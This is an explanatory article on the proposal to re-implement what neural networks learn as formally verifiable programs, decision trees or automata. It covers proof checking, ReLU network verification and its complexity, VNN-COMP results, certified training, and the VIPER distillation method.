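# Re-implementing what neural networks learn in forms that are easier to verify

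## The proposal to learn with a neural network and run something else

Most capable AI systems in use today are neural networks, which are large collections of numbers that a computer has adjusted, over many rounds of trial and correction, until the system does its task well. Engineers can measure how a network behaves on the inputs they test, but they can rarely explain how it arrives at its answers, so they can rarely guarantee what it will do on other inputs.

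One proposed remedy is to use the network only to discover an algorithm that works. After training, a person or another AI translates the algorithm into a different computational form, proves mathematically that the new form behaves acceptably, and runs it in place of the network. The new form might be an ordinary program, a decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no tests that ends in an output) or a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol). The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the best-known version in *Provably safe systems* (2023), as a way to keep control of AI more capable than people. In this scheme, the trained network is the *source network*, the form that replaces it is the *re-implementation*, or "the copy" for short, and *extraction* is any procedure for producing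 the copy from the network.

### Networks, specifications and proofs

In a May 2022 interview about his turn to AI research on the podcast *80,000 Hours* (Wiblin and Harris 2022), Tegmark described a neural network as a set of simulated neurons that send signals to one another. Its parameters, which he called "knobs", control how strongly each neuron affects the others. To train the network, someone defines good performance, such as answering many questions correctly, and a computer adjusts the knobs to improve the score. Large language models already had hundreds of billions of knobs in 2022. After training, running the network is just arithmetic with the final settings, but these come without any explanation of what each one contributes.

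A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a system must do. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, give a small one for a program that adds two binary numbers. Each number is a list of bits with the smallest place first, and two rules fix its value. The empty list has value 0. A list that starts with the bit x and continues with the list r has value x + 2·value(r). So the list 1, 1 has value 3 and the list 1, 0, 1 has value 5. For any two valid lists v and w, the specification demands that add(v, w) contain only 0s and 1s, and that

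value(add(v, w)) = value(v) + value(w).

For the two lists above, the output 0, 0, 0, 1 has value 8 and meets the specification. The specification does not give the programmer a method for adding.

Tests can expose a mistake in such a program but cannot rule one out. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs of 64-bit lists, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need some 10²² years. A proof covers all of them at once, and longer lists too. Take the schoolbook method, which pads the shorter list with zeros, works through the places in turn and carries. At each place it meets a bit a from one list, a bit b from the other and a carry c, and it produces an output bit s and a new carry c′ such that a + b + c = s + 2c′. There are only eight combinations of a, b and c, so anyone can check this equation completely. Write r and q for the rest of the two lists, and suppose that the method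 handles those correctly. Then

value(a, r) + value(b, q) + c = (a + b + c) + 2(value(r) + value(q)) = s + 2(value(r) + value(q) + c′),

and the last expression is the value of the list that the method outputs. When the bits run out only the carry is left, and the method writes it down. By induction it adds lists of every length correctly. Formal verification consists in producing an argument like this one in a notation that a machine can check.

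Such arguments are hard to find, Tegmark and Omohundro explain, because a proof is a string of symbols and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. With only two symbols, there are about a trillion strings of length 40. If a good subgoal splits the task into two separate proofs of length 20, there are only about two million candidates. Checking a proof requires no search. The checker reads the proof once and confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. A proof checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

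This asymmetry carries much of the proposal's weight, because it allows people to accept proofs from an author they do not trust. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which describes a general framework for AI with quantitative safety guarantees, draws the consequence that humans need to understand neither the system nor the proof, only the short code of the checker. (They also need to have asked for the right thing, which no checker can confirm.)

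Until recently, finding proofs took so much expert labour that few software projects attempted it. Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4, the core of an operating system, as one whose proofs people completed with "gargantuan effort". In 2023 they predicted that AI would soon take over that labour, and later results support the prediction. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a Microsoft team used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures, and the models produced over 100,000 lines of machine-checked proof within weeks.

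### What Tegmark and Omohundro propose

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications. George Necula introduced the idea in his 1998 thesis. In the plan, AI first discovers algorithms and knowledge, then turns them into proof-carrying code. Finally, industry adopts hardware and operating systems that run only code whose proof meets a standard suited to the risk. People write the specifications, with AI helping them to leave nothing out. AI may write the code and the proof, but it may not write the program that checks the proof.

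Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful deployed systems "will generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models look far too messy for easy formal verification. They acknowledge that this consequence of their proposal is controversial.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect verified software that replicates a network's functions to perform as well as the network did, because they conclude that the black box "helps for learning, not for execution". Networks learn so well because they are differentiable. A tiny change to any parameter changes the error by a tiny amount, and calculus gives the direction of improvement for all the parameters at once, so training can reduce the error in small steps. Changing one character of a Python program, by contrast, usually breaks it or makes it do something unrelated, so a search for the best program has to work through an exponentially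 large set of separate candidates. But differentiability is an advantage only for learning, and after training, a network is one massively parallel way of computing among many.

The first half of this argument is sound and explains why a project that wants programs in the end would still begin with a network. The second half needs the extra assumption that every skill a network can learn can also be written as a tidy program. This does not follow from the fact that networks are not the only way to execute a skill.

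Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that nothing weaker than proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in all models has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. The blog Bayesian Investor, in a largely sympathetic response, accepts the inference only if people specify exactly the properties they need and the search for proofs has unlimited computing power. With limited computing power, a failed search may be only weak evidence of danger, because a true property of a finite machine may have no proof shorter than a check of all its states.

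In the same response, Bayesian Investor also questions where learning would take place if powerful hardware runs only proven code, since training a new network requires running it repeatedly before anyone has proved anything about it. Bayesian Investor suggests that the training software might have to prove that information about the network can leave the training run only through the process that checks its safety. Developers would also lose the chance to experiment with an unsafe network to find out why its proof failed, a drawback that Bayesian Investor thinks is played down in the 2023 paper.

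### Two routes out of the network

One of two ways to get the code is to have the model write out what it knows. Language models already write programs, and Tegmark and Omohundro compare this with what people do. A brain is also an inscrutable network, yet a physicist can describe in symbols how objects fall. They caution that humans are the only species that does this fairly well, so a machine may need roughly human-level general intelligence before it can turn its own knowledge into code. Some researchers think that safety measures would come too late if they became available only then.

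The other is to give a second AI full access to the first one's weights and have it work out the algorithm from them. Tegmark and Omohundro call this artificial neuroscience, but the usual name is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs from its weights and internal activations. Unlike someone who studies a brain, the investigator can read every connection and record every neuron. Most research in the field aims to diagnose or improve a network's trustworthiness, whereas the goal of the 2023 proposal is verified code. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes its automatic conversion of small networks into Python as "a modest first step" in this direction.

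Reading the weights works even on a network too simple to describe anything, as long as an outsider can recover the structure of its internals. Asking a model to write out its knowledge can work however tangled its internals are, but the model must be able to express its skill as code.

### From intelligible intelligence to vericoding

Tegmark and Omohundro trace their approach partly to "Intelligible Intelligence", a plenary talk Tegmark gave at the AI conference IJCAI in Stockholm in July 2018. According to an attendee's notes, *Impressions and Links from IJCAI, ECAI 2018* (2018), the talk was about building trust in AI systems through understanding, since people have a better chance of steering systems they understand better. The notes do not mention replacing networks, but this was part of a two-year grant project that began five days after the talk. The project page, Templeton World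 Charity Foundation's *Intelligible Intelligence*, describes an algorithm that would transform networks into "maximally simple traditional computer code" for people to read or for verification tools to analyse. The intended applications were modest by later standards, such as making the software that recommends probation decisions understandable.

By the 2022 interview, Tegmark had made extraction the second stage of a general method, after training a neural network. His example was Galileo, who as a boy could catch an apple because the neural network in his head had learned how apples fly, and who later wrote the shape of the path as an equation. Software that engineers can verify uses such equations to guide rockets to the space station, and Tegmark argued that the rockets fly just as well. His group had written a program that recovered 100 physics formulas from tables of numbers alone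 and took about an hour to find the elliptical orbit that had taken Kepler four years. These cases are favourable because short formulas are known to exist in physics, whereas nobody has yet shown one for holding a conversation.

When Tegmark spoke to Wiblin and Harris, he still required the extracted system to be one "that you completely understand". By December 2023 he had dropped that requirement. In *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk on the paper with Omohundro, Tegmark (2023) grants that the AI's tool and its proof may both be far too long for any human to follow, and he trusts the checker instead. Weight reading is prominent in the talk, which describes an "AI neuroscientist" that distils what the black box has learned and re-implements it in a form better suited to verification. Tegmark demonstrates this with binary addition. He also predicts that most of a large language model's parameters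 will turn out to store facts rather than algorithms. If so, engineers could move the facts into a database and would need proofs only about the much smaller remainder.

Two years later, Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk with the same title, urges people not to deploy their most powerful networks at all. Instead, networks should learn and then "vericode" what they have learned. *Vericoding* means having an AI write both a program and the proof that it meets a formal specification. This version doesn't involve the neuroscientist. Tegmark conjectured that the fraction of its knowledge a network can extract grows with its intelligence, noting that cats cannot code, while people can code a modest fraction of what they know. The dependence on intelligence was a drawback of this route in 2023, but here it is a reason for hope. The analogy gives only limited support, since even people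 can code only a modest fraction. Tegmark (2026), in *Neural network interpretability*, a talk abstract from September 2026, similarly describes the ultimate challenge as enabling AI systems to "self-export" their learned algorithms and knowledge into formally verified code.

The change of emphasis also changed what counts as evidence. Bursuc and colleagues report that language models solved between 27% and 82% of vericoding tasks, depending on the programming language. Each task gives the model a specification, so success shows that the model can write a correct program on request, but not how much of its own skill ends up in the program.

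### Explaining, compressing and verifying a network

Several other lines of research also respond to the opacity of neural networks, but they differ from re-implementation in what finally runs. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, distinguish using inherently interpretable models from explaining the decisions of a complex one. An explained model is still the system that runs, so an error in the explanation misleads the user but doesn't change the system's behavior. An error in a re-implementation is an error in the running system itself, which is worse for the task, but a proof about the re-implementation applies to the system that runs.

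Compression makes a network smaller or simpler, but the result is still a network. Michaud and colleagues first compress the network by rewriting its weights in a cleaner form and rounding those very close to whole numbers. They then convert the "fuzzy and continuous" network into a program that is "precise and discrete".

Researchers can also try to verify the network itself by proving statements directly about its weights. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows this because its framework does not restrict how the core system is built, and it lists replacing the network with verifiable software as a complementary approach. Tegmark and Omohundro allow for an opaque AI that must supply a proof for each action it recommends. In that case the guarantee applies to the action, and the network stays in use.

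### The four premises

The case for re-implementation rests on four premises, which its proponents do not number themselves:

1. Some computational forms are easier to verify than neural networks.
2. People or AI systems can move learned algorithms into those forms.
3. The resulting proofs are about what matters.
4. The copy loses little of the source network's performance.

Sceptics have doubted that the first premise holds for the most powerful systems, where it would matter most. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was unconvinced that provable safety is feasible for general AI and pointed out that a revision of physics could make a proof irrelevant. The blogger Bayesian Investor suspects that proofs will be intractable for anything more powerful than GPT-4, even after translation into traditional software, but admits to having no strong argument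 for this and wants people to try. For the second premise, proponents can point to small successes and a conjecture about larger ones.

The third premise depends on the specification. Adding two numbers is easy to specify formally, but a chatbot that never gives harmful advice is hard to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world that the specification would have to include. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* discusses this example, and a forum post, *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, raises the need to refer to the real world as its first objection to the whole approach. Even small specifications can be flawed. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of theirs by hand and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy.

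Testing the fourth premise takes two measurements that are easy to confuse. *Fidelity* is the share of tested inputs on which the copy gives the same output as the source network. *Task performance* is how well a system does the task. Suppose a network answers 950 of 1,000 test questions correctly and its copy gives the same answer on 970. The copy's fidelity is 97%. Its score could be as low as 920, if the network was right on all 30 questions where they disagree, or as high as 980, if the network was wrong on all 30 and the copy was right. High fidelity is therefore not the same as good performance, and it isn't strictly necessary for it. A copy that has been proved correct should disagree with the network wherever the network is wrong.

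All four premises have to hold for the same copy, but satisfying some can make others harder to satisfy. An engineer could transcribe a trained network into Python one multiplication at a time. The transcript would match the network on every input and lose no performance, so the second and fourth premises would hold, but it would contain the same billions of unexplained numbers and be no easier to verify. At the other extreme, a decision tree with five tests is easy to verify but may do the job badly.

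## Why some computational forms are easier to verify than neural networks

### On and off units

Most tools for verifying neural networks handle networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs. If the result is positive, the unit is *on* and outputs that result; otherwise it is *off* and outputs 0. Once we fix which units are on, the network behaves like a linear formula, and linear programming, a fast standard method, can decide whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any computer to check one at a time.

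A small case shows how a verifier avoids most of the patterns. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, describes how to write a rule with two conditions as a ReLU network. Take the rule "output 1 if x ≥ 3 and y ≥ 2, otherwise output 0", where x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 9. The network computes

g = max(0, x − 2) − max(0, x − 3),

h = max(0, y − 1) − max(0, y − 2),

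z = max(0, g + h − 1).

Here g is 1 if x ≥ 3 and 0 otherwise, h is 1 if y ≥ 2 and 0 otherwise, and the output z is 1 only if both g and h are 1. The five units have 32 possible on/off patterns, and whole-number inputs produce nine of them. An equivalent decision tree tests whether x ≥ 3 and, if so, whether y ≥ 2. It has three leaves, the points where the tree stops and gives an output.

Suppose we want to prove that the tree outputs 0 whenever x + y ≤ 4. We only need to check its three leaves. Two of them output 0, so they cannot violate the property. Inputs reach the third leaf only if x ≥ 3 and y ≥ 2, so x + y is at least 5 and the property does not apply.

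For the network, a verifier would usually let x and y be any real numbers in the range, which includes the whole ones. It could solve 32 linear problems. It does better to split only on the units max(0, x − 2) and max(0, y − 1):

- If both are off, g and h are 0, so g + h − 1 is −1.
- If only the x unit is on, h is 0. Since max(0, x − 3) is never less than x − 3, g is at most 1, and g + h − 1 is at most 0.
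- If only the y unit is on, the same argument works with g and h exchanged.
- If both are on, g is at most x − 2 and h is at most y − 1, so g + h − 1 is at most x + y − 4, which is at most 0.

In all four cases z is 0. Simple bounds were enough for the other three units, whatever their state. At this size the network takes hardly more work to verify than the tree, but adding a unit can double the number of patterns, while adding a test to a tree adds only one leaf. The work of verifying a network therefore depends on how many units the verifier can leave unsplit.

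*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of networks with 300 units. While searching for a solution, the program lets a unit's output temporarily disagree with its input, then repairs the disagreement. It splits on a unit only after five repairs. It also keeps tightening the bounds on every unit, and splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough for the bounds to determine the rest.

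The test networks were 45 prototypes that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. One property to prove was that if another aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold (low scores are good). Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The proofs took about 4.6 days of computing and 1.5 million splits, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. General-purpose solvers did far worse than Reluplex on eight simpler questions. Given four hours for each question, two solvers answered none and no solver answered more than three, while Reluplex answered each in at most 93 seconds.

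### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a given ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. It is in NP because a proposed input is easy to check, and it is at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to find truth values that make every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

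1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + (1 − r)))

is 1 if this clause is true and 0 if it is false. It needs one ReLU unit. A network that adds up the results for n clauses outputs n exactly when all of them are true. So a method that quickly verified every ReLU network would also quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle, and nobody knows a method that does. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repairs flaws in the original proofs, without doubting the result, and shows that the problem stays hard for networks with a single layer. According to *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), networks in practical use easily meet the conditions for hardness, so simply building shallower networks is no way out.

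This worst-case theorem almost certainly rules out a method that is fast on every network, but it doesn't establish how hard any particular network is to verify, including those that training tends to produce. Even networks modelled on the hardness proof can be practical to verify. The 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for network verifiers, included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools solved all 100.

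Like neural networks, Boolean circuits pose an NP-complete verification problem, and ordinary programs pose a harder one. The NP-completeness of network verification alone therefore doesn't justify re-implementation, since the same argument would count against most of the forms that could replace the network.

### What network verifiers handle in 2026

Thirteen tools entered VNN-COMP 2026, whose main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The tool computes linear upper and lower bounds on what the units can output across a region of inputs. If the bounds leave the answer open, it splits the region or the units' states into cases and uses a graphics processor to work on many of them at once. The table gives its results on seven of the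 24 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Proved | Refuted | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 300 units per network | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Encoded 3-SAT formulas | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier for 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifiers trained for verifiability | 27 | 11 | 22 |
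| Traffic sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Neural network verification has improved greatly since Reluplex. Three tools resolved every question about the aircraft networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, came within 56 instances of the winner, although its makers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. If AI makes proofs about programs easier to produce, it may well do the same for proofs about networks.

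The result for VGG16 shows that size alone does not make a network impossible to verify. But each of those 18 questions is only about whether limited changes to some or all of the pixels in one photograph can alter its label. A small enough region of inputs leaves few units undecided, even in a huge network. Verification is harder for questions about all inputs, and for transformers, the type of network behind language models. The competition's transformer benchmark has two image classifiers, which its proposers shrank to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters because transformers are so hard to verify. Another benchmark concerns sentences, but the tools verify only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that receives each sentence as 30 numbers. The proof does not cover the separate language model that produces those numbers.

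Accepting the tools' verdicts also requires more trust than the 2023 proposal would allow. Eight of the thirteen tools made at least one wrong claim or failed to back a claimed violation with a valid counterexample. The winner was one of the eight, with a single error. Tools do not yet have to supply a proof when they declare that a property holds, and Ladner and colleagues call requiring one a longer-term goal. Rounding can also cause errors. Many verification methods assume exact real numbers, but the network runs in arithmetic that rounds, so the two can disagree when an output lies very close to the limit.

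### Trees, automata, circuits and programs

A decision tree whose tests each compare one input with a number divides the space of inputs into boxes, one per leaf. To verify the tree, a program checks whether each leaf's box contains an input for which that leaf's output is forbidden. If the property is linear, as in the example above, each check takes a few additions, because a sum over a box is largest and smallest at its corners. A tree with 10,000 leaves needs 10,000 such checks. The advantage extends beyond yes-or-no properties. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 result by Barceló and colleagues that questions about why a model made a decision can be answered in time that grows moderately with the model's size for trees, but not for multilayer networks.

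Model checking verifies a finite automaton by searching its states. The verifier starts at the initial state, follows every transition until it finds no new states, and checks whether any state it reached is forbidden. An automaton with 1,000 states and 10 input symbols has 10,000 transitions, and searching them covers input sequences of every length. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the property concerns the order of events, a second automaton can encode the specification. The verifier then searches both automata together, and either confirms the property or returns a sequence that violates it. The weakness of model checking is that an automaton describing 40 two-valued components may need 2⁴⁰ states, which is over a trillion.

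A Boolean circuit combines input bits through "and", "or" and "not" gates. To check a property, an engineer adds gates that output 1 whenever the property fails, and a solver looks for an input that produces this 1. This search is a satisfiability problem, like 3-SAT, so verifying circuits is no easier than verifying ReLU networks in the worst case. The practical advantage of circuits is that every wire carries exactly 0 or 1, so rounding cannot make the running circuit behave differently from the circuit in the proof.

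Programs with loops are, in theory, the hardest of these forms to verify. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) explains that, by Rice's theorem, no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct. Every tool therefore has to rely on human help, accept only some programs, or sometimes fail to verify a correct one. Even a four-line program can be hard to verify. One such program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Nobody has proved that it stops for every starting number.

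Many loops are tractable because they have a known invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. For the program that adds binary numbers, the invariant is that after k places, the output so far plus the carry times 2ᵏ equals the sum of the numbers formed by the first k bits of each input. The verifier checks that any single pass preserves this equation, instead of checking an unlimited number of runs. Finding the invariant is the hard part, and no procedure finds one for every correct program.

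Despite Rice's theorem, verification has worked much better for programs than for networks. Urban and Miné describe how aircraft makers use formal methods. Astrée, a tool that analyses C code, checks programs of a few million lines for errors such as numerical overflow and invalid memory access, and raises very few false alarms. In the same process, engineers use Frama-C to prove individual functions correct in parts of the software. An automatic solver handles 95% of the statements that these proofs require, and people help with the rest. The proofs assume that errors such as invalid memory access are absent, which Astrée checks. This experience supports the first premise better than any theorem about complexity. However, engineers wrote this software to strict standards, with meaningful functions and variables. A program produced from a network has this advantage only if the extraction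 recovers such structure.

### When the form does not fit the algorithm

The computation needed to check a copy depends on the copy's size, and the wrong form can make the copy enormous. The standard example is parity, the task of saying whether a string of n bits contains an odd number of 1s. In a decision tree for parity, every leaf must test all n bits. If a leaf left one bit untested, flipping that bit in an input that reaches the leaf would not change the output, even though it changes whether the number of 1s is odd. The tree therefore needs 2ⁿ leaves, which is over a billion for 30 bits. An automaton needs only two states, "odd so far" and "even so far", for strings of any length.

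Automata are impractically large for some other tasks. To decide whether the first half of a 60-bit string equals the second half, an automaton that reads the string from left to right must be in a different state after each possible first half, so it needs at least 2³⁰ states. A program can do it with a short loop that compares each bit in the first half with the corresponding bit in the second. How easy a form is to verify therefore depends on the algorithm it has to express, and whoever extracts the copy needs some idea of the algorithm before choosing the form.

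The theorem by Katz and colleagues also sets a limit here. If a fast procedure could turn any ReLU network into an exactly equivalent decision tree, checking the tree's leaves would solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which hardly any computer scientist believes is possible. So for some networks, an exact tree is either enormous or very hard to find. Anyone re-implementing a network therefore has to hope that the useful algorithms it learned avoid this problem, or accept a copy that only approximates the network.

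Applying a model repeatedly also multiplies the cases to check. A *policy* is a rule that maps each observed state to an action, and a robot or a game player applies it at every step. If a tree policy has 10 leaves, 20 steps allow up to 10²⁰ sequences of leaves. But if an engineer finds a set of safe states and proves, for each leaf, that no action leads out of it, those ten checks cover any number of steps. Such a set is called an *invariant*, and the method also works for networks. One VNN-COMP benchmark concerns networks that mark out such sets for control tasks with two to six state variables, and three tools settled all 12 of its instances.

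If the environment has a manageable number of states, the form of the policy hardly matters for verification, so there is no need to replace a neural network to make it easier to verify. The tool that Gross uses computes the probability that a policy meets the requirement, to within a small numerical error. It uses only the policy's action in each state the policy can reach, so a network is as easy to check as a decision tree. In his experiments, language models wrote the weights of small networks directly, and all 18 policies in the main test achieved the best possible probability. In one further run, a repair raised a policy's agreement with known optimal actions to 98.4% but broke a safety requirement. The model checker detected the violation, and the language model corrected the weights.

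A form that is easy to verify can still be impossible for a person to read. Kohler and colleagues criticize VIPER, a method that trains decision trees to imitate neural networks, because its trees have too many rules to be interpretable. A computer can quickly prove a property of a tree with thousands of leaves, but a person who cannot read the tree is unlikely to notice a bad behavior that the specification does not rule out.

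### Networks trained for easier verification

The main alternative to re-implementation is to keep the network but train it differently. Ordinary training lowers the error on a set of examples. *Certified training* also computes bounds on the network's outputs over a region around each example, and lowers the worst error those bounds allow. A network that does well in this training therefore tends to have tight bounds when a verifier checks it.

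Developers can also train networks to have units that rarely switch between on and off. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2x − y), where x and y lie between 0 and 1. Here 2x − y ranges from −1 to 2, so the verifier may have to split on the unit. If training adds 1 to this sum, it ranges from 0 to 3, so the unit always passes it on unchanged and the verifier doesn't need to split. Developers can encourage this by penalizing units whose sums can be either positive or negative.

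A network's internal arrangement affects how hard it is to verify. Relusplitter, a VNN-COMP benchmark, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but contains more units that switch, which makes verification harder. Other arrangements make verification easier, so the form that is easier to verify may itself be a network. For example, fast verification methods exist for "two-level lattice" networks, which have a special layout, and the competition's examples contain up to 67 million parameters.

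Certified training still lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained this way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network of standard width classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95%. For 66.0% of the images (the certified accuracy), the verifier could also prove that the classification would stay correct if each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness scale. When the permitted change rose to 8/255, accuracy fell to 57.2% and certified accuracy to 35.5%.

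The training was meant to make verification easier, but verification still limited the results. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.6% of the images for the standard network at the smaller change, and on 14.3% for a wider version. The wider network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but its certified accuracy was lower, at 60.3%. There were enough extra timeouts to account for the whole drop, so the wider network may be just as robust but harder to verify.

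This approach has a clear advantage over extraction because nobody has to translate the algorithm into another form, and the proof applies to the system that developers trained. It also doesn't need the second premise. But most of its certificates are limited. A robustness proof for one photograph doesn't cover the next, so the verifier has to run again for each one. And a network with a fixed number of inputs cannot add numbers of every length, so no certificate for it can be as general as the proof about the adding program.

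## Training decision trees, programs and automata to imitate a network

The most direct way to move a learned algorithm into another form, as the second premise requires, is *distillation*, which trains a copy to imitate the network's outputs without using its weights. Anyone who can run the network on inputs of their choice can do this, however complicated its internals are.

Training a network first can help even when the aim is a decision tree. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) found that trees learn poorly on their own. On cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart has to move so that the pole standing on it does not fall, a tree that imitated a trained network scored 200 out of 200. A method that refits a tree at every stage of trial and error had reached only 104.3 after 200,000 practice runs. Imitation is easier because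 the trained network supplies a good action for each state immediately, whereas in trial and error a reward may arrive many steps after the action that earned it.

### How VIPER trains a tree

The obvious procedure is to record the network at work and fit a tree to the recording, but this often fails once the tree takes over. A network that drives well stays near the middle of the road, so the recording contains nothing about how to get back from the edge, and a small error soon takes the tree there. VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, deals with this through a loop borrowed from DAgger, an older imitation method:

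1. In the first round the network controls the system. In every later round the latest tree does. VIPER records the states that the system reaches.
2. It runs the network on each of these states and stores the network's action as the correct answer.
3. It adds the new answers to those from earlier rounds.
4. It draws a training set from all the stored states, choosing each one with a probability proportional to the cost of a mistake there.
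5. It fits a new tree to this training set and returns to step 1. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the tree that did best in tests.

DAgger has no counterpart to step 4, which requires a measure of cost. Let Q∗(s, a) be the total reward to expect if the system takes action a in state s and the network makes every later decision. Let V∗(s) be the reward to expect if the network makes the decision in s too. If the tree's action is π(s), its loss in that state is

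V∗(s) − Q∗(s, π(s)).

This is the loss from letting the tree make one decision before the network takes over again. It is zero where the tree and the network agree, and negative where the tree chooses better.

The total reward lost by replacing the network with the tree equals, on average, the sum of the losses in the states that the tree visits. This follows from replacing the network one decision at a time. First the tree makes only the first decision of a run and the network makes the rest, then the tree makes the first two, and so on until the tree makes them all. Each time the tree takes over another decision, the expected reward falls by the average loss in the state where it makes that decision. The sum covers the states that the tree visits, which is also why VIPER collects its states by running the tree.

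VIPER weights the states before it fits the next tree, so that tree's actions are not yet available. It therefore weights each state s by the value lost by taking the worst possible action, V∗(s) − min Q∗(s, a), where the minimum is over all actions a. For networks that produce only a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability in place of Q∗.

Suppose a limit on the tree's size forces one leaf to serve two states, A and B, which need different actions. The system is in state A 90% of the time, where an error adds a loss of 0.1, and in state B 10% of the time, where an error adds a loss of 10. Plain imitation counts every disagreement with the network equally, so the leaf takes A's action and is wrong in B, for an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. VIPER weights each state by its frequency times the loss from an error, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for A and 0.1 ×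 10 = 1.0 for B. About 92% of its training set therefore comes from B, so the leaf takes B's action and the expected loss is 0.09. VIPER's tree has the lower loss even though its fidelity on these two states is 10%, compared with 90% for plain imitation.

Losses like these are common in control tasks, where one wrong move can end the run and lose all later reward. For such tasks, Bastani and colleagues prove an upper bound on the lost reward that grows linearly with the length of the run, provided the tree is accurate in the critical states. The corresponding bound for DAgger grows quadratically.

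### VIPER's trees and their proofs

The 2018 results cover four tasks, including half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) and toy Pong (a simplified version of the Atari game in which a wall replaces the opponent).

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward | Property proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21.0 | 21.0 | Small changes to five chosen states do not alter the action |
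| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | The player never loses (after a repair) |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | None |

The first three rewards are the highest possible. In Atari Pong, plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score, ten times as many as VIPER did.

The proof for toy Pong relies on the invariant that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen must return there within 40 steps, and so can never have passed the paddle. When Bastani and colleagues checked this with an automatic solver, it found a counterexample: if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The decision tree had played 50 test games perfectly. The source network handled the same starting position, so the extraction had introduced the error. Either adding one test at the top of the tree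 or slightly lengthening the paddle removed the error, and the solver then proved in under five seconds that the player never loses. It remained unknown whether the network had other faults of this kind.

The remaining proofs are narrower than one might expect from the rewards. For Atari Pong, the researchers had no exact description of how the game moves from one state to the next, so they could prove only that the tree's action stays the same near particular states. A cart-pole run lasts 200 steps, but the safety proof covers only ten and uses a linear approximation of the laws of motion. The researchers also wanted to prove that a cart-pole controller always brings the pole back to rest from nearby positions, but neither the network nor its tree had this property. They did prove it for a tree that imitated a conventional controller from control theory, which engineers can compute without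 a network.

VIPER's trees also leave out perception. The Pong network played from the screen, but its tree received seven numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity. Separate software extracted these numbers from the image, and a proof about the tree does not cover that software.

Kohler and colleagues later tried much smaller trees. Their method, INTERPRETER, lets a test compare two inputs, as in "is the ball higher than the paddle?", whereas VIPER's trees compare a single input with a fixed number. The method outputs a short Python program. With 64 nodes, these programs matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games (again using object positions, not pixels), but they could not control two simulated walking robots, Walker2d and Hopper. Trees that test one input at a time performed far worse than the networks on the Atari games, however many nodes they had.

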